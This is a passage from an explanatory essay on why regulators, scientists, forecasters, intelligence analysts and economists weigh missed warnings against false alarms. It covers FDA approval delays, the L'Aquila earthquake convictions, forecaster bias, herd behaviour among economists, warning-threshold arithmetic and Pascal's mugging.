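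The beta-blocker timolol is a good example because a large trial measured its effect on deaths. Norwegian researchers gave timolol or a placebo to 1,884 people who had recently survived a heart attack and reported the results in April 1981. Over an average of 17 months, 98 of the 945 patients on timolol died (10.4%), compared with 152 of the 939 on the placebo (16.2%). The FDA approved timolol for this use in November 1981.

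Suppose that 200,000 Americans a year survived a heart attack and could safely take timolol, that half of them would have received it, and that it would have worked as well for them as for the Norwegians. Timolol would then have prevented or postponed about 5,800 deaths among each year's patients (5.8% of 100,000). If the delay began when the trial was published, it lasted seven months and led to about 3,400 such deaths. A critic could instead date the delay from 1975, when a trial of practolol had already suggested that beta-blockers help heart attack survivors. The delay then lasted about six years and led to about 35,000 such deaths, but a regulator who had acted on the 1975 result alone would have been relying on a trial of the drug that was blinding people.

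The assumption that half the patients would have received timolol is probably too high. Stephen Soumerai of Harvard and his colleagues found that only 21% of eligible elderly patients in New Jersey received any beta-blocker after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992, years after the approval. At that rate, each year of delay would have caused about 2,400 deaths. Even this figure may be too high, because American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol, on the market since 1967. The delay probably did cause deaths, but a reasonable estimate could be several times larger or smaller than the one a campaigner publicises.

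### How AIDS patients became visible

People with AIDS in the 1980s were in a different position from heart patients. They had a diagnosis, expected to die within a few years and often knew the names of the drugs in trials. Many lived in cities where they could organise. Activists in New York founded ACT UP in March 1987, and on 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones that blamed the agency. The artist David Wojnarowicz wore a jacket with a request to leave his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS.

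The people who stood to lose from a delay could now speak for themselves, and politicians listened. In April 1988, 14 years after Schmidt's remark, a House subcommittee had held hearings on the development and availability of AIDS drugs. Within two weeks of the protest, the FDA issued new rules to speed up access to drugs for life-threatening illnesses. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a rise in the number of immune cells. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials.

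Protest was only one reason the FDA approved drugs faster. The agency approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application and in the same month that ACT UP formed. The Reagan administration also wanted less regulation. Some activists later saw drawbacks to faster approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, urged the FDA not to give accelerated approval to the drug saquinavir without a larger trial. The group feared that patients would have more drugs to choose from and no way of knowing which ones prolonged life.

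### Reputation as a rival explanation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour more broadly in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The FDA has a small staff and depends on companies and doctors respecting its judgement, so it protects its reputation with several audiences, including scientists, patients and Congress. An approval is hard to reverse once many patients depend on the drug, and withdrawing it amounts to a public admission of error. The agency can end a delay at any time, and it learns more while it waits.

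On this account, the FDA would be cautious even if Congress never held a hearing, because it would lose the respect of doctors and scientists if it approved bad drugs. Kelsey's case fits this view. She resisted approving thalidomide before the drug's harms had made anyone fear such a disaster, and the law at the time gave her little power to resist.

Both explanations fit the AIDS case, because patients' anger threatened the FDA's reputation and exposed it to blame. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease received more news coverage and when the richest group representing its patients had more money. This counts against the idea that the agency simply fears approving anything. It doesn't show which explanation is better, because a regulator who wanted only to avoid blame would behave the same way. The finding also suggests that patients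 with an obscure disease and no organisation wait longest.

### What faster reviews did

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications for priority drugs within six months and most others within a year (later ten months).

Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had been worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life. They called this figure an extreme upper bound, so the comparison strongly favours speed. But they inferred the benefit from drug sales rather than counting the patients who lived longer, and they assumed that $100,000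 bought a year of life. Peltzman had also relied on sales to measure how much good a drug does, although this time the method made the FDA look better.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn linked the FDA's review deadlines to later safety problems. They reported that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before the deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before the deadline (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The interval is wide because companies withdrew few drugs. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected their figures but stood by their conclusion.

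Nicholas Downing and his colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), a new safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a prominent warning on the label or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn. Problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline, and 2.2 times as frequent among those with accelerated approval. However, they were less than half as frequent among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days as among the rest.

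A quick review is therefore not dangerous in itself. Reviewers may finish early when the evidence is clear and use all their time when it is doubtful, so drugs approved near a deadline would have more problems even if nobody had hurried. The deadline may also push reviewers to approve doubtful drugs that they would otherwise have studied longer. The two explanations call for different remedies, and these results do not distinguish between them.

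The arthritis drug Vioxx shows that a harmful drug can attract blame even when few of its victims can prove that it harmed them. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month review, and the manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common, so most patients could not show that Vioxx had caused theirs. Yet the Senate held a hearing within two months, and David Graham, an FDA scientist, testified that the drug might have harmed more than 88,000 Americans. Like deaths among patients waiting for a drug, these harms could mostly be estimated only statistically, but critics could name the drug and the agency that had approved it.

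### Setting the standard of proof by the severity of the disease

A drug trial starts from the hypothesis that the drug has no effect, as the laboratory in the first section did with its pesticides. Requiring strong evidence of an effect lets some hazardous pesticides through, but it keeps some useful drugs out, because the effect being tested is a benefit rather than a harm. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial, whatever the disease.

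Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what the limit on the chance of approving a useless drug would be if it depended on the harm each error does. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. The researchers estimated the harm of each disease from American data on death and disability, and looked for the limit and trial size that would minimise the total expected harm. The best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly. By these estimates, the usual limit is far too strict for some diseases and slightly too lenient for others.

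An example shows why the limit can be so high. Suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 useful ones, in trials large enough to detect 80% of the useful drugs at the 2.5% limit. The regulator will approve 25 useless drugs and reject 200 useful ones. If it raises the limit to 25%, it will approve 250 useless drugs but reject only about 17 useful ones. It will therefore approve 225 more useless drugs and about 183 more useful ones. The change is worthwhile if rejecting a useful drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is easy to believe for a disease that kills within months.

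The result depends on how many of the drugs work. Isakov and her colleagues assumed that half do. If only 200 of the 2,000 did, the higher limit would let in 405 more useless drugs and only about 37 more useful ones, so rejecting a useful drug would have to be about 11 times as harmful as approving a useless one to justify the higher limit. Their calculation also leaves out some drawbacks of a lenient standard. Patients and insurers would pay for many useless drugs, and a company whose drug was already on sale would have less reason to run a better trial.

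### Approval lags and policy since 2020

The FDA's lag behind Europe has largely reversed. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA had taken a median of 322 days to review new drugs during the previous decade, compared with 366 days for the European regulator. In recent years the FDA has approved about two-thirds of its new drugs before any other country did. Most of the remaining delay comes from the trials, which take years, so shortening a ten-month review can remove only a small part of it.

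During the COVID-19 pandemic, the possible harm from delay was easy to see. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the FDA did so nine days later, while more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease. Critics attacked the FDA for those nine days, a gap that would have gone unnoticed with most drugs. Even so, the process was far faster than usual. The economist Casey Mulligan, in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", because it improved both health and the wider economy. Mulligan adds that delay causes another hidden harm, because people who cannot get an approved treatment may turn to unproven ones that the FDA does not regulate.

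Congress still investigates approvals. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its two main trials had conflicted, and 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers had voted against treating the favourable one as primary evidence that the drug worked, while the other was uncertain. Two House committees investigated and reported in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities".

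Since 2025 the FDA has moved further towards speed. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision in one to two months. The next month it published more than 200 letters declining to approve drugs, so outsiders can now check some of its reasons for caution. In February 2026 its leaders said they would normally require one main trial instead of two. With the 2.5% limit and trials that detect 80% of useful drugs, this change raises a useless drug's chance of passing from one in 1,600 to one in 40 and lowers a useful drug's chance of failing from 36% to 20%. The FDA still wants other supporting evidence, which should catch some of the additional useless drugs.

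In a 2025 dispute over Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in boys, both the patients harmed by the treatment and those waiting for it were identifiable. A senior FDA official had overruled his own reviewers in 2024 to let more patients have it. After two teenagers who had received it died of liver failure, the agency asked the manufacturer on 18 July 2025 to stop all shipments. Families waiting for the treatment protested, and ten days later the FDA allowed shipments to resume for boys who could still walk.

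## When a missed warning is punished more than a false alarm

Like drug regulators, other scientists and officials can have more to fear from a missed warning than from a false alarm. In October 2012 an Italian judge sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each, after finding that they had wrongly reassured people who then died in an earthquake. Economists, however, have missed nearly every recession of recent decades, and hardly any have suffered for it.

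### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, since December 2008. According to Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, there were about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. One on 30 March reached magnitude 4.1. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, was telling people that a strong earthquake was close. The regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, although no seismologist could have known whether more would come.

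Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, called experts from the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisory body on disasters, to a meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March. He later testified that he had wanted to calm people through a "media operation". Shortly before the meeting, his deputy Bernardo De Bernardinis told a local television station that the tremors were normal for the area and that there was no danger. He was wrong to add that the steady release of energy was a good sign, because small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one.

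At the meeting, the experts said that nobody could predict earthquakes. The minutes also record the view that the shocks were extremely unlikely to grow stronger. At the press conference afterwards, De Bernardinis did not correct his earlier statement.

Many families in L'Aquila had a custom of going outside after a strong shock, in case a stronger one followed. On the night of 5 April, shocks of about magnitude 4 struck at 10.48 p.m. and 12.39 a.m., but some of these families stayed indoors. At 3.32 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

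### What the courts held

The trial judge, Marco Billi, wrote that science was not on trial for failing to predict the earthquake (UPI, 2013), though many scientists believed he had convicted the seven for that reason. Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that Billi accepted that prediction was impossible, but held that the law required the commission to assess the risk carefully. He reasoned that if scientists cannot predict an earthquake, they cannot rule one out either. He found that the commission's members had assessed the risk superficially and had given the public incomplete and reassuring information.

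Billi also had to link the reassurance to particular deaths. He asked relatives and friends whether each victim had gone outside after earlier shocks, had heard about the meeting, and had then behaved differently. He left out victims who had stayed at home for other reasons, and an elderly woman whose roof fell too quickly for her to have escaped. According to *L'Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal*, he concluded that 29 people, fewer than one in ten of those killed, had died because the reassurance changed their behaviour.

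In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists. According to Crispi, it ruled that the meeting had not been an official session of the commission, so it judged each person's statements separately. It found no evidence that better science would have led the experts to a different assessment, and nothing reassuring in what they had said about predicting earthquakes. It also held that the Civil Protection Department was responsible for informing the public.

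De Bernardinis worked for that department. The court found that he had spoken outside his expertise, before hearing the experts, and had told people something untrue. It upheld his conviction on some counts and reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court confirmed both decisions in November 2015. AGI (2016) reported that a judge acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial.

Legal scholars have criticised even the narrower ruling. Crispi objects that the appeal judges treated an earthquake that nobody could rule out as one that De Bernardinis should have foreseen. It is also hard to know what the victims would have done if he had spoken more carefully.

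The courts did not require anyone to raise a false alarm. De Bernardinis could have said that a strong earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that people should keep to their usual precautions. That would have been accurate whether or not an earthquake followed. He lost his case because of a reassurance he gave on television, which was as easy to quote as any false alarm. The scientists had said much less in public, but they spent two years under a six-year sentence and another year waiting for the supreme court to rule.

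Giuliani, who had raised the alarm, also got into trouble. He had reportedly predicted an earthquake at the end of March in Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres from L'Aquila. It did not come, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading panic, which was far milder than a conviction for manslaughter.

### Why weather forecasters may warn too often

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk of a storm. When a storm arrives without a warning, people know when it happened, who was harmed and which forecaster they saw on television the evening before. A needless warning usually causes each viewer little more than a change of plan.

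Television weather forecasters appear to overstate the chance of rain. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, for 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90% for the next few days, the figure was about right, but its forecasts overall leaned towards rain, especially in the warmer half of the year. The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel gave a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time. He explains that viewers resent rain that spoils a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. The National Weather Service, which doesn't compete for viewers, showed little of this bias, while local television stations showed more.

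Exaggerating the probability of rain protects the forecaster at some viewers' expense. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might pay for a tent if the chance of rain is 20% but not if it is 5%. If the channel says 20% when its evidence supports 5%, the couple wastes money on the tent.

A notorious miss can push forecasters further toward over-warning. On 15 October 1987 Michael Fish, a BBC weather presenter, told viewers that a woman had rung to say a hurricane was on the way, and assured her that there wasn't one. That night a violent storm killed 18 people in Britain. Fish had also forecast strong winds, and has said that he was talking about a different storm, but broadcasters have replayed the clip ever since. The Meteorological Office then set up a national service for severe weather warnings. British journalists now refer to a "Michael Fish effect", in which presenters describe the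 worst case to avoid being caught out. The evidence for this habit is mostly anecdotal.

Something similar may have happened after the L'Aquila convictions. On 31 January 2013, three months after the verdict, officials in Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany that had just had a moderate earthquake, advised people to spend the night outside in case of a stronger one. No stronger earthquake followed. The verdict may have influenced the officials, although the recent earthquake was also a reason for the advice.

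A disaster can also make forecasters warn less. In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, after the National Weather Service had issued a warning. An official review found that many residents had not taken shelter at once, partly because they heard sirens so often. Harold Brooks and James Correia (2018) studied American tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found that in 2012 the share of warnings that were false fell abruptly, as did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about. They infer that the agency had put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Joplin may have contributed to this shift, since the problem there appeared to be too many warnings.

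### Intelligence analysts and surprise attacks

Intelligence analysts also have reason to fear a missed warning. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that everyone hears about a failure like Pearl Harbor, while a successful warning may go unnoticed even inside the government. This is another example of the preparedness paradox.

In the spring of 1973 Egypt seemed to be preparing for war with Israel. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly preparations anyway. No attack came, and Zeira's judgement looked better than before. In early October Zeira again thought war unlikely, but on 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Elazar had kept his job after the false alarm in the spring, but after the missed warning in October an official inquiry recommended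 removing both him and Zeira.

An agency that has suffered such a surprise may want its analysts to warn more often. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that reforms of this kind cannot prevent surprise, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and leaders often dismiss a correct estimate. More warnings also mean more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive. If an enemy attacks once in ten years, and twice a year holds exercises that look just like preparations for an attack, an agency that warns every time will be right once in 21 warnings. Leaders will learn to treat the warnings as routine. Unlike a storm, an enemy can encourage this by holding more exercises.

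Betts also doubts that changing analysts' incentives would solve the problem. Analysts will warn about everything if the agency fires them for missing an attack, and keep quiet if it fires them for false alarms. Rewarding accuracy alone will not help much either, because an analyst who always says "no attack this week" will almost always be right. Chan, in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, likewise argues that judging warnings by their accuracy requires considering how leaders use them. Chan also warns of bias in case studies of past failures. A historian who knows that Egypt attacked in October can easily pick out the signs of it and forget that similar signs in the spring led to nothing.

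### Economists who miss recessions together

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 recessions, defining a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell. They compared the average private-sector forecast with that of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty.

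| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, private sector | Recessions missed, IMF | False alarms, private sector | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 |

Even the few early successes may overstate the forecasters' skill, since some of those forecasts were probably for countries already in recession. Mother Jones cites a count of 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which an economy grew one year and shrank the next. The IMF predicted none of these contractions in its forecasts from April of the first year.

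In the first row of the table, private forecasters missed more than 18 recessions for every false alarm. Fear of false alarms could explain this pattern, but so could honest forecasting. A growth forecast is a single best guess, and recessions occurred in only 12% of the years studied. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will still predict growth because it is more likely. The economist could warn people by publishing the 30%, but the study compared only the best guesses. It also averaged the forecasts, which hides any individual who forecast a recession.

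An and colleagues say that forecasters might lose more reputation by being wrong than they would gain by being right. But forecasters underestimated booms as well, so the paper finds somewhat more support for the explanation that they lacked information. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast of that year's growth was about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of looking alarmist cannot explain why forecasters underestimated booms, though a general reluctance to stand out might.

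Excessive optimism harms the public. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) found that recessions and budget problems were more likely in countries whose growth the IMF had earlier overestimated. To test whether optimism was a cause, they used the fact that some IMF officials assigned to countries are habitually more optimistic than others. Governments and companies that expect too much growth presumably borrow too much.

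In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings before the financial crisis of 2007–08. In April 2007, a few months before credit markets froze, the IMF's main economic report had described the risks to the world economy as less threatening than six months earlier. The evaluators blamed groupthink, weak analysis and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. They also found problems with incentives. Some senior staff told them that strongly contrary views could ruin a career, while people whose conventional forecasts proved wrong suffered no penalty.

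### Why it is cheap to be wrong with the crowd

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains this kind of behaviour with a model of investment managers that applies equally well to forecasters. In the model, some forecasters are skilled and the rest are guessing, and nobody knows which are which, including the forecasters themselves. Skilled forecasters draw on the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes, while guessers go wrong at random. Agreement between two forecasters is therefore a sign that both may be skilled, even if both turn out to be wrong.

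Suppose that half of all economists are skilled, and that recession and growth are equally likely. The skilled economists all reach the same conclusion, which is right 80% of the time, while the others do no better than a coin toss. Two economists honestly report what their own evidence suggests. An observer initially gives each a 50% chance of being skilled, then uses Bayes' rule to update those chances once the outcome is known.

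| Result for one of the two economists | Chance that this economist is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, and the other was right too | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, and the other was wrong too | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Being wrong alone damages an economist's reputation far more than being wrong along with others. Now suppose that the first economist publicly forecasts growth, and the second has evidence of a recession. If the second is expected to copy the first, observers learn nothing from agreement, so the second economist's reputation stays at 50% whatever happens. Dissent would raise it to 53% if it proved right and lower it to 13% if it proved wrong. The second economist therefore gains by dissenting only if at least 92% sure of being right. The public would want to be warned of a serious crisis even if it were much less likely than that.

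The result depends on skilled forecasters making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, observers would judge each forecaster on accuracy alone, and agreeing with the others would offer no protection. There is some evidence that real employers punish dissent. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate.

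The model probably understates the rewards for being right when others are wrong. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the IMF in September 2006 that a collapse in house prices would cause an American recession, and he became famous when it did. An economist with little reputation to lose may find such a gamble attractive.

The economists who missed the financial crisis could share the blame, and no single economist had to answer for the failure. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen the crisis coming. A group of eminent economists replied the following July that the main reason was a failure of "the collective imagination of many bright people".

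### What decides which error costs more

Let v be the chance that people notice the harm from a missed warning in time to ask who should have warned them, and let d be the chance that they then blame this particular assessor. If m is the penalty for someone who is blamed, and f is the expected penalty for a false alarm, the missed warning costs the assessor more when

v × d × m > f.

Suppose that m is 100 units and f is 10. A television forecaster who misses a storm will almost certainly be criticized the next morning. If v is 100% and d is 90%, the expected penalty is 90 units, nine times the penalty for a false alarm. For a chemist who kept quiet about private doubts over a solvent that causes cancer decades later, v might be 10% and d only 2%, because so many others also kept quiet. The expected penalty would be 0.2 units.

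A recession is as visible as a storm, so v is high for economists. But if 50 economists stay silent and share the blame equally, d is 2% for each, and the expected penalty is 2 units, a fifth of that for a false alarm. If a government made one economist responsible for warning of recessions, d might rise to 90% for that economist, and the expected penalty for missing one would exceed that for a false alarm. The L'Aquila appeal shows how much such a duty can matter, since the judges cleared the scientists partly because informing the public was someone else's job. De Bernardinis, Zeira and Fish were also easier to blame because of what they had said.

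Even when a missed warning is punished nine times as heavily as a false alarm, an assessor may still be safer staying silent if the harm is unlikely. For the hazards with a 5% probability discussed earlier, the punishment for a missed warning would have to be 19 times as heavy for warning to be as safe as silence. Heavy punishment for missed warnings therefore mainly encourages warnings about fairly likely harms, such as storms already on the weather map.

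Experts can also avoid both penalties by refusing to advise. JURIST's *Italian court overturns manslaughter convictions of six scientists* (2014) reports that scientists around the world feared the L'Aquila prosecutions would deter experts from helping governments assess risks. The day after the 2012 verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the Major Risks Commission in protest.

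## How likely a disaster must be before a warning is justified

The public's warning threshold is F/(F + M), where F is its loss from a false alarm and M is its loss from a missed warning. An assessor's own threshold depends in the same way on the penalties the assessor expects. Suppose an assessor would lose 8 units of reputation for a false alarm but only 2 for silence before a disaster, because many colleagues stayed silent too. An assessor who cared only about reputation would then warn only if the harm was more than 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, likely. If the public would lose 10 units from a false alarm and 990 from a missed warning, its threshold is 1%.

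A warning benefits neither the public nor the assessor when the probability of disaster is below 1%, and it benefits both when the probability is above 80%. In between, the assessor stays silent even though the public would be better off with a warning. At a probability of 20%, for example, the public loses an average of 8 units with a warning (80% × 10) and 198 without one (20% × 990). The assessor loses an average of 6.4 units by warning and 0.4 by staying silent.

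Most assessors also care about the public, and even a little concern narrows the gap. If an assessor gives a unit of public loss a hundredth as much weight as a unit of personal loss, the threshold drops from 80% to about 40%, and if the weight is a tenth, to about 8%. Sharing the blame for a warning also lowers the threshold. If ten assessors sign it and split the penalty, each risks 0.8 units, and a purely selfish signatory would warn when the probability of disaster is above 29%. This may be one reason people in the *Crying wolf* experiments were less reluctant to warn when they would not be the only one.

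An assessor's threshold can also be lower than the public's. The previous section's television forecaster, who would lose 10 units for a false alarm and 90 for a missed storm, has a threshold of 10%. If needless warnings harm the public enough to put its threshold at 25%, the forecaster will warn too often.

### Does silence preserve credibility?

Assessors sometimes argue that staying silent is good for the public because, if they raise a false alarm now, people will ignore them when a worse danger comes. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?*, the blog post that recommended scoring alarmists' predictions, objects to the assumption that people get only one chance to raise an alarm. The strength of the assessors' argument depends on how much trust a false alarm destroys and how often they will need that trust later.

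Suppose 80% of people heed a warning, and only they take precautions and benefit from them. A correct warning then saves 80% of 990, or 792 units, and a false one wastes 80% of 10, or 8 units. Suppose also that one false alarm cuts the share who heed later warnings to 76%, and that the assessor expects 0.2 later disasters of the same size (for example, a one-in-five chance of one). The lost trust adds an expected loss of 4% × 990 × 0.2, or about 7.9 units, so the total loss from the false alarm is about 15.9. The threshold for warning rises from 1% to 15.9/(15.9 + 792), or about 2%. An assessor who sees a 5% chance of disaster should therefore still warn.

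This calculation assumes that trust never recovers and that the assessor will warn of every later disaster. It leaves out any trust gained from a correct warning and any money people save by ignoring later false alarms. It also assumes that staying silent before a disaster does not reduce trust, although surveys suggest that it does.

Silence is easier to justify if a false alarm destroys more trust or if there will be more disasters in the future. The table shows the public's threshold under different assumptions.

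| Share who heed warnings after a false alarm | 0.2 later disasters | 2 later disasters | 4 later disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 67% |
| 0% | 17% | 67% | 80% |

The selfish assessor's threshold of 80% would be justified only if a single false alarm made everyone ignore the assessor through four later disasters. If a missed warning also destroyed trust that completely, the threshold would be only 45%. Researchers have measured losses of trust for tornado warnings that are much closer to the table's first row.

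Frequent warnings may do more damage than occasional ones. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) notes that people respond differently to repeated false alarms than to a single one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modelled the long-run effect of repeated false alarms and found that the best probability threshold for issuing a warning can be far higher than 2%.

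In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, precautions cost almost nothing, and a weather service is equally likely to forecast any probability from 0% to 100%. The service issues a warning when the probability reaches a threshold, w, and the share of people who heed its warnings equals w, so a threshold of 30% gets 30% compliance. Raising the threshold makes more people heed each warning, but more of the harm then comes without one. The share of harm that comes after a warning is 1 − w², so warnings prevent a share w(1 − w²) of all harm, which is greatest when w is about 58%. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

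They also considered people who are more tolerant of false alarms. In one case, about 40% of people heed warnings if the threshold for issuing them is a 1% chance of disaster, and 79% do if it is 30%. When precautions cost 1% of the loss they prevent, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the total cost by more than half.

But these versions assume that the harm follows half of all forecasts. Roulston and Smith find that choosing the best threshold reduces costs by less than 5% when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, as they are for most disasters. In that case, people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the service can hardly ever issue. Roulston and Smith also assume the link between false alarms and compliance, and they call the real relationship poorly understood. Their results give a weather service good reason to be selective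 about routine warnings, but weaker reason to stay silent about a disaster that may come once in a century.

People may also ignore a warning they believe. A commenter on the crying-wolf post points out that the boy and the villagers may disagree about how much worse a wolf attack is than a false alarm. If he thinks it is 100 times as bad and they think it is ten times as bad, he will call them once the chance of a wolf reaches about 1%, but they will want to come only once it reaches about 10%. If he states the probability, each villager can decide whether to come.

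Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people act on stated probabilities. American students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, and others saw only a recommendation calculated from it. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only if the loss was more than 75% likely. When the loss was that likely, students who saw the probability bought protection 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the recommendation.

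False alarms made both groups less likely to follow later warnings, especially the group given bare recommendations. In a second study, explaining how the recommendation was calculated made little difference. When the forecast supported what students would have done anyway, recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities. The loss occurred in about half the rounds, so the students had far more practice than anyone gets with catastrophes.

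### When the stakes are enormous

The probability at which a warning is justified for the public keeps falling as the loss from a missed warning rises. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would save 8 billion people from a disaster, and an economist values each life at $1 million. The threshold is then about 1 in 800,000. If the economist also counts the future people who would never be born because of the disaster, and there are a thousand times as many of them, the threshold falls to about 1 in 800 million. Critics object that anyone could use this reasoning to justify any warning by imagining a large enough disaster.

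Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, named it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, which argued that tiny differences between tiny probabilities could dominate the behaviour of an AI that maximised expected value. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will repay him at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is about 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

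Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. Similarly, the larger the disaster a warning describes, the less likely it may be to happen. If a new disease has a 1% chance of killing a million people and a 0.001% chance of killing a billion, each possibility adds 10,000 expected deaths, so the larger death toll is no better a reason for precautions than the smaller one. But the probabilities of real disasters may not fall this fast as the death toll rises.

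A precaution against a very unlikely catastrophe might itself cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants to ban fossil fuels because of a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has to consider whether the ban could cause an economic collapse that leads to nuclear war. If nobody can tell which of the two chances is greater, the size of the disaster is no reason to prefer either policy.

These objections have little force against warnings of disasters that are merely unlikely. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry for people interested in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), criticizes some people's use of the term for any high-stakes argument, whatever the probability. A 1% chance is 100 trillion times as large as the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise.

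The cost of precaution is a more practical objection. In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense. But he points out that most choices carry risks either way, so a government that tried to avoid every risk could neither act nor choose inaction. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for extra caution about catastrophes because people sometimes underestimate the expected value of preventing enormous losses, and politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future.

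Sometimes nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether regulators should then follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense when people have no reliable probabilities, face an outcome they could hardly accept, and care little about what they would give up to avoid it. Sunstein doubts that the last condition often holds, because eliminating the worst cases for climate change or AI would mean giving up a great deal. If a society faced 20 catastrophes of unknown probability, removing even one might leave it with no money to deal with a lesser disaster that had a 90% chance of happening.

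Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring a net gain of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, would ban the technology, although many countries could easily bear the loss. But where a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be imprudent, he considers strong precautions reasonable, and accepts that people may end up taking too many.

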